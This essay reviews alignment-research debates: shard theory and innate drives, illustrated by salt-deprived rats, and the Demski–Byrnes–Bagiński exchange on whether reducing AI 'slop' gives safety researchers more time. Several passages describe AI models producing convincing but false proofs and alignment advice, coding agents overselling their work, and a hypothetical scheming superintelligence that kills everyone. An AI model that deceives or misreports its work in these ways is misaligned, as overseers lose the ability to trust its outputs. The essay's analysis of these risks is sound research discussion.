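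That is a reasonable way to describe the rats, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a value's strength comes from the rewards that built it. The rats' experience with the salt lever was entirely bad, and they still wanted it. The claim that animals learn which things in the world to value still stands. No gene specifies a metal lever, and a rat that hadn't learned what the lever predicted would have had no reason to approach it. A person's attachment to a particular friend is presumably learned too.

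Pope's plan to give an AI values the way people acquire them also becomes harder. A designer who copied only reward and prediction would leave out any drives that switch on in particular states, and might not notice until such a state arose. Byrnes drew a more hopeful lesson from the same rats. Evolution gave them a suitable goal for a situation they had never met, so AI designers might learn from how it did this. He imagined a component that recognises what an AI is thinking about and rewards it for thinking about the right things, though he wasn't sure this was a good idea.

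Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made the broader criticism that shard theory isn't a theory or even a hypothesis, because it mostly restates the common view that neural networks are collections of heuristics. He thought it neglected the most interesting question, which is how simple heuristics combine into something that pursues goals. Turner agreed that this was a substantial gap. He said he had got stuck and burned out before he could develop the theory further, and had decided to focus on experiments instead.

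The salt result partly answers Ngo, because it counts against the theory, which must therefore have predicted something. But once the theory includes innate pointers, it becomes much harder to say what would count against it. When Filan asked how genes could influence religiosity, Pope suggested that they might affect how rewarding awe feels. That is possible, but almost any inherited trait could have a similar explanation.

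Other researchers have built innate drives into the learning process. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models an agent with a drive that grows as its body moves away from a healthy state. For example, the drive could be the square of the gap between the body's sodium and a target of 10, and the reward could be the amount by which the drive falls. Three units of salt would then bring a reward of −9 if the body is at 10, but +27 if it is at 4. This explains why salt tastes good only when the animal needs it. The model could explain the rats' first approach to the lever only if the agent also applied the drive to salt it expects but has not yet tasted.

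Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that sets its goals. Byrnes is still revising the details. In a January 2026 update to his later post, he wrote that some bodily predictions, at least in people, seem to extend further into the future than he had claimed.

### From values to conduct

In a short exchange with Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, Bagiński pointed out that knowing what people value isn't enough to predict what they will do. He wrote that people's effect on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, depends on more than their deepest motives and the values they would endorse on reflection. Nanda agreed, but said he had been responding to a more specific claim.

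Bagiński's point is hard to dispute. A researcher may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe but misjudge which work will help. They may also adopt their colleagues' views without noticing, which is close to the worry about AI companies in Bagiński's post with Buteau. Neither he nor Nanda addressed the harder question of how much these other influences matter compared with a person's values.

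## Would less sloppy AI give safety researchers more time?

In February 2025, in the comments on Abram Demski's post *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Bagiński and Byrnes discussed what safety researchers should work on. Slop here means AI output that looks convincing but is wrong or empty. An AI that produced less of it could help safety researchers more, but it might also become dangerous sooner.

### Demski's argument

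Demski started from a scenario by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. Wentworth thought slop was more likely to cause catastrophe than scheming, where an AI deliberately deceives its makers. In the scenario, a company builds an AI that can speed up research and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI gives an answer that looks right but is wrong. The company's researchers could only test it properly by building a superintelligence, which might kill everyone, so they rely on their own judgement and accept the answer. They then use AI to build more powerful AI, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

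Demski had seen a harmless version of this in his own work. When he asked AI models to prove something new, they gave plausible-looking arguments that assumed what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a little while, and the holes in o1's proofs took him longer to find. Because the models could discuss established mathematics fluently, he would have expected them to write valid steps fairly easily but never reach the conclusion. Instead, they reached it through clever arguments with unjustified steps. He suspected that training was rewarding answers for being convincing, and he thought "reasoning models" such as o1 were a move in the wrong direction.

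Demski wanted researchers to make AI more coherent, in a broad sense. An AI should be able to apply what it knows in one context to another, correct its mistakes instead of defending them, and recognise the limits of its knowledge. He thought logical induction might help. This is a mathematical method for assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, with formal guarantees about the quality of its reasoning. Some people he knew had long considered it risky to bring these ideas into mainstream AI, because AI would then advance faster. Demski suggested that safety researchers might do such work anyway, and even publish it, though he called the argument conjectural.

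### Is sloppy AI just weak AI?

Byrnes thought the argument treated how powerful an AI is and how sloppy it is as separate qualities, when they are nearly the same thing. To him, an AI that produces slop is one "that doesn't work very well". If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should fail too, so it will never turn itself into a superintelligence. Making it less sloppy would then mean making it more powerful. On this reading, Demski was proposing to solve a hard problem by quickly building extraordinarily powerful AI and asking it for the solution.

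Demski answered that a company can quickly find out whether a proposed change makes its next model perform better, and discard it if not, but needs much longer to find out whether the change will cause trouble several generations later. A sloppy AI could therefore contribute real improvements while giving bad advice about their long-term effects. Demski had watched a developer try a tool that was supposed to build a whole application from a single prompt. It seemed like magic on the first simple examples, but the developer's excitement faded over a few hours. Demski expected later tools to impress people for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years, before anyone saw what was wrong.

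This is a good reply to Byrnes's narrower point, since a system can be strong where feedback is fast and weak elsewhere. But Byrnes also argued more broadly that people can build a superintelligence by trial and error but can't align one that way, so they will probably be able to build it before they know how to align it. If an early AI fails to solve the alignment problem, he argued, somebody will build the superintelligence anyway, whether the AI produces slop, admits that it doesn't know, or deceives people. People can also be wrong about alignment without AI misleading them. Byrnes gave the example of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in his opinion wrongly believes he has already solved the problem.

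Demski agreed that this mattered. His position depended partly on "I don't know" being a much better answer than convincing slop, which is true only if someone at the company would act on that answer. He agreed that sharing almost any insight into capabilities with the leading companies would be a bad idea if they didn't care about their own AI's assessment of whether it was safe to proceed.

### Three days for one

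Bagiński joined the discussion by setting out what he took Demski to be saying:

1. AI currently lacks safety-helpful capabilities, meaning abilities that would substantially speed up AI safety research.
2. At some point it will get them.
3. By default, they will arrive at roughly the same time as dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would let a misaligned system cause a catastrophe. Researchers will then have little time to use the helpful ones.
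4. It therefore makes sense to speed up the helpful capabilities now. Even if the dangerous ones also come sooner, researchers will have more time to prepare with AI's help.

The last step doesn't follow from the other three alone, because it also requires that researchers can bring the helpful capabilities forward by more than the dangerous ones.

Byrnes identified this gap. If work brings both forward by one day because they are the same thing, he argued, nobody should do it. He pointed out that safety researchers who merely want better AI assistants could hibernate for six months and wake up to them, which obviously wouldn't improve anyone's situation. He gave JargonBot, a LessWrong feature that explains technical terms, as an example of a tool that helps safety work a little with almost no added risk. He thought Demski had assumed without justification that reducing slop was like JargonBot,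 and his own guess was the opposite.

Bagiński replied that he had been thinking of work that brings the helpful capabilities forward by three days and the dangerous ones by one. Suppose both would otherwise arrive on day 1,000. If researchers bring the helpful ones forward by 90 days and the dangerous ones by 30, the helpful ones arrive on day 910 and the dangerous ones on day 970. Researchers lose 30 days overall but get 60 days with a capable assistant before the dangerous capabilities arrive. At Byrnes's one-to-one ratio, if both come 30 days sooner, researchers lose the same 30 days without getting any time with the assistant first.

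Whether the 60-day window justifies the lost time depends on how much the AI helps. Without the intervention, researchers have 1,000 days of unaided work. With it, they have 910 unaided days and 60 aided ones, so each aided day must be worth one and a half ordinary days for them to break even. That requirement seems modest, but it rises quickly as the window shrinks. If the helpful capabilities move forward by only 45 days, the window is 15 days long and the AI has to triple the pace of research. If they move forward by 33 days, the window is three days long and the AI has to make research eleven times as fast. So a ratio slightly better than one for one isn't enough in practice. The calculation also favors the intervention by treating all research days as interchangeable, when some preparation, such as negotiating a treaty, may take months however good the assistant is.

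Bagiński gave no evidence for the three-to-one ratio. He was describing the kind of intervention the argument needs, and Demski hadn't proposed a figure either.

### What else stands in the way of superintelligence?

Byrnes had a reason for the one-to-one ratio. He thought the main obstacle to dangerous superintelligence was AI's inability to form a correct and coherent understanding of any complex subject. Overcoming that is more or less what Demski meant by reducing slop. If it is the last major obstacle, anyone who removes it for safety research also removes it for everything else. Byrnes asked Bagiński what he thought the main obstacle was, if not that.

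Demski replied by picturing all the tasks people might want AI to do as a landscape, with easy tasks in the middle and harder ones further out. AI's abilities grow outwards from the centre. If AI extrapolates well from what it has learned, its performance declines gently with distance, but if it extrapolates badly, performance falls off a cliff, so it does one task almost perfectly and fails at another nearby. Demski thought cliffs were dangerous because people test the tasks they can easily check, see excellent results, and assume the AI is just as good a little further out, a mistake the AI may also make about itself.

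But he granted that better extrapolation would probably make AI's abilities grow much faster. The picture therefore supports the view that gentle slopes are safer than cliffs at any given level of ability, but it doesn't challenge Byrnes's ratio. Byrnes noticed this and repeated his question. He argued that any path to superintelligence must eventually include AI that extrapolates better, so the world will get the benefits and drawbacks of such AI sooner or later, and safety researchers might as well do something else in the meantime. He also doubted that getting such AI tomorrow instead of in twenty years would appreciably lengthen the time between it and superintelligence. That would require a second bottleneck that holds superintelligence back more today than it would in twenty years.

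Computing power is the obvious candidate for a second obstacle. Suppose superintelligence requires both better extrapolation and a supply of chips that won't exist until day 1,000. If researchers achieve better extrapolation on day 910 instead of day 1,000, they gain 90 days to use it without bringing superintelligence any closer, because the chips still arrive on day 1,000. Byrnes rejected this because he thought the world already had far more computing power than a superintelligence would need. He added that people who disagree with him tend to think more computing power is also the only way to get better extrapolation, in which case both obstacles would be overcome at the same time.

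In a separate answer to Byrnes's question, Bagiński mostly agreed about the main bottleneck, but said an AI might still understand the subjects needed for safety research without understanding all the others that would make it dangerous. He thought it might also have to master a few extra subjects, since he didn't expect knowledge to divide so neatly. He said it could be enough for an AI to "babble" clever new mathematical concepts while a human researcher threw out the bad ones, which wouldn't require superintelligent reasoning about minds. He doubted that a shortage of mathematics was what mainly held safety research back, but thought this might help some people and that Demski would like to see it.

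The pruning idea is the stronger of the two, because it allows the AI to stay sloppy. If one concept in fifty is useful and a mathematician can reject a bad one in ten minutes, finding each useful concept takes a little over eight hours of checking, which could be time well spent. If judging each concept takes a week, finding a useful one takes nearly a year, and the mathematician may do better alone. So pruning works best for ideas that people can judge quickly, but Wentworth was worried about ideas that they can't. Mastery of a limited set of subjects is harder to defend, because research on how AI systems form goals or deceive people draws on knowledge that would also help someone build a more capable or more deceptive system.

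Nobody replied to this comment, so Byrnes never said whether he had further reasons for insisting on one to one, a possibility Bagiński had allowed for in a footnote. Bagiński was mostly steelmanning Demski in this thread. In a 2026 post, by contrast, he described his model of what generates "alignment problem intuitions" as tentatively held but personally endorsed. He claimed no originality for the model and said many of its concepts needed further scrutiny.

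Bagiński's exchange with Vladimir Nesov about "foom" bears on how long any window would last. Nesov had predicted only that a scalable process eventually matures, not that it grows explosively. He added that while something is scarce, extreme cases are rare and work poorly, so people don't worry about them. In his view, the situation then looks stable, although people can still influence it.

If the process is AI research done by AI, Nesov's claim is compatible with almost any answer to Byrnes. There would be plenty of time to use helpful systems before dangerous ones arrived if the research took ten years to mature, but very little if it took ten weeks. Nesov's practical point is that people have more influence beforehand, when the lack of precedent also gives them an excuse to ignore the problem.

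### Fewer mistakes instead of more time

Bagiński's reconstruction is clearer than the post, but it isn't quite Demski's argument. When another commenter asked why less sloppy AI wouldn't speed up capabilities just as much as safety, Demski said he expected it to speed up capabilities. He thought it was too simple to ask only whether safety or capabilities was advancing faster. The leading companies were racing ahead anyway, and he wanted them to make fewer mistakes.

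Demski compared the situation to giving magic shoes to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff. The shoes increase running speed, but they also improve reaction time, perception and even wisdom. With them, the teenager might fall sooner or might be able to stop just before the edge. Demski thought the choice was hard, but he would hand over the shoes if the aim was for the teenager to reach adulthood.

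Demski's more concrete example was an invented technique called "belief propagation", which makes an AI apply its knowledge in almost every relevant context. If the inventors keep it secret, then two years later a model called GPT-7 proposes safety measures that are superhumanly convincing but inadequate. The companies adopt them, and after a few more rounds of development a scheming superintelligence kills everyone. If the inventors publish, GPT-7 assesses its own safety proposals realistically, and AI advances faster but more safely. Demski admitted that the story assumes an unrealistically good invention.

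This argument can hold even at a ratio of one to one. Suppose publishing the technique brings everything forward by 30 days and opens no window, but lowers the chance of a company relying on a fatal non-solution from 50% to 40%. Publishing is then worthwhile unless 30 more days of research would have reduced the risk by at least ten percentage points. These figures are illustrative, but a month of research would have to be remarkably productive to reduce the risk that much.

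It also answers Byrnes's advice to wait. He was right that a superintelligence must extrapolate well, but the improvement may come too late. In Demski's first story, the companies commit themselves to bad safety measures while their AI is still sloppy, and the system that finally overcomes the sloppiness kills people. The same improvement could lead to a different outcome if it came before the important decisions. The weak point is still the companies' behaviour. If they would build superintelligence whatever their AI advised, better advice wouldn't lower the 50%, and the 30 days would be lost with no benefit.

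Another commenter objected to publishing because belief propagation seemed too close to the core of AI capability. The commenter preferred to keep such ideas among trusted people until the leading companies were seriously trying to align their systems. At that point, the commenter argued, a result that made small models ten times as efficient should be enough to get a company's attention. Demski thought this plan was doomed because training would become more expensive and outsiders would find it ever harder to do anything significant. If the companies had to be persuaded to listen eventually, he preferred to start early.

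### Work that people can and can't check

Demski's complaint about proofs was about the models of early 2025. In a footnote to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, he set a test for later models. A colleague had predicted that Demski would soon need a team of mathematicians to find the errors in AI proofs. Demski answered that he could always ask for a machine-checkable version, which lets a program check every logical step, and count it as a failure if the AI couldn't produce one.

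If an AI passed this test well before superintelligence arrived, researchers who need proofs would have time to use it, which would count against the third step of Bagiński's reconstruction, at least for mathematics. But the result wouldn't establish the ratio, which depends on how much sooner a particular piece of work makes each capability arrive. Mathematical skill also carries risks, since it helps with designing better AI and attacking ciphers.

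A proof checker also wouldn't remove all slop from alignment research. Demski hoped for help with the theory of tiling agents, which is about when one agent can justifiably trust another enough to leave its decision procedure alone. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about such agents follows from its assumptions, but not that a real AI satisfies those assumptions or that the theorem defines trust the way people need. Convincing mistakes could still appear in the definitions, which are much harder to check than the proof.

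Much of alignment research is open-ended in this way, while a good deal of capabilities research aims to improve a measurable score. Suppose a year of ordinary progress brings forward the skills needed for capabilities research by 30 days and those needed for alignment by only 10. That would reverse Bagiński's ratio and make special work on open-ended tasks look attractive. But such a gap would also fit Byrnes's view. If good judgement on open-ended problems is what AI still lacks on the way to superintelligence, giving AI that judgement to help alignment researchers would make it available to everyone else too.

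There is some evidence that a weaker AI system can be less sloppy than a stronger one, so slop may not simply be a form of weakness. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less than Anthropic's systems do, but is also less competent at tasks that are loosely specified or hard to check. This is one user's experience, and the post acknowledges that running AI on very difficult, hard-to-check tasks probably makes overselling more common or more visible.

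The comparison suggests separating two aims that Demski grouped together: making AI right more often about difficult subjects, and making it admit when it is wrong. The first makes AI more capable, so Byrnes's one-to-one ratio is a reasonable guess there. The second could save researchers a lot of checking, even if the AI is wrong just as often and solves nothing new. This also has some dual use, since an agent that recognises its own failures will waste less time on them, but a three-to-one ratio is much easier to believe for this kind of work than for better reasoning in general.
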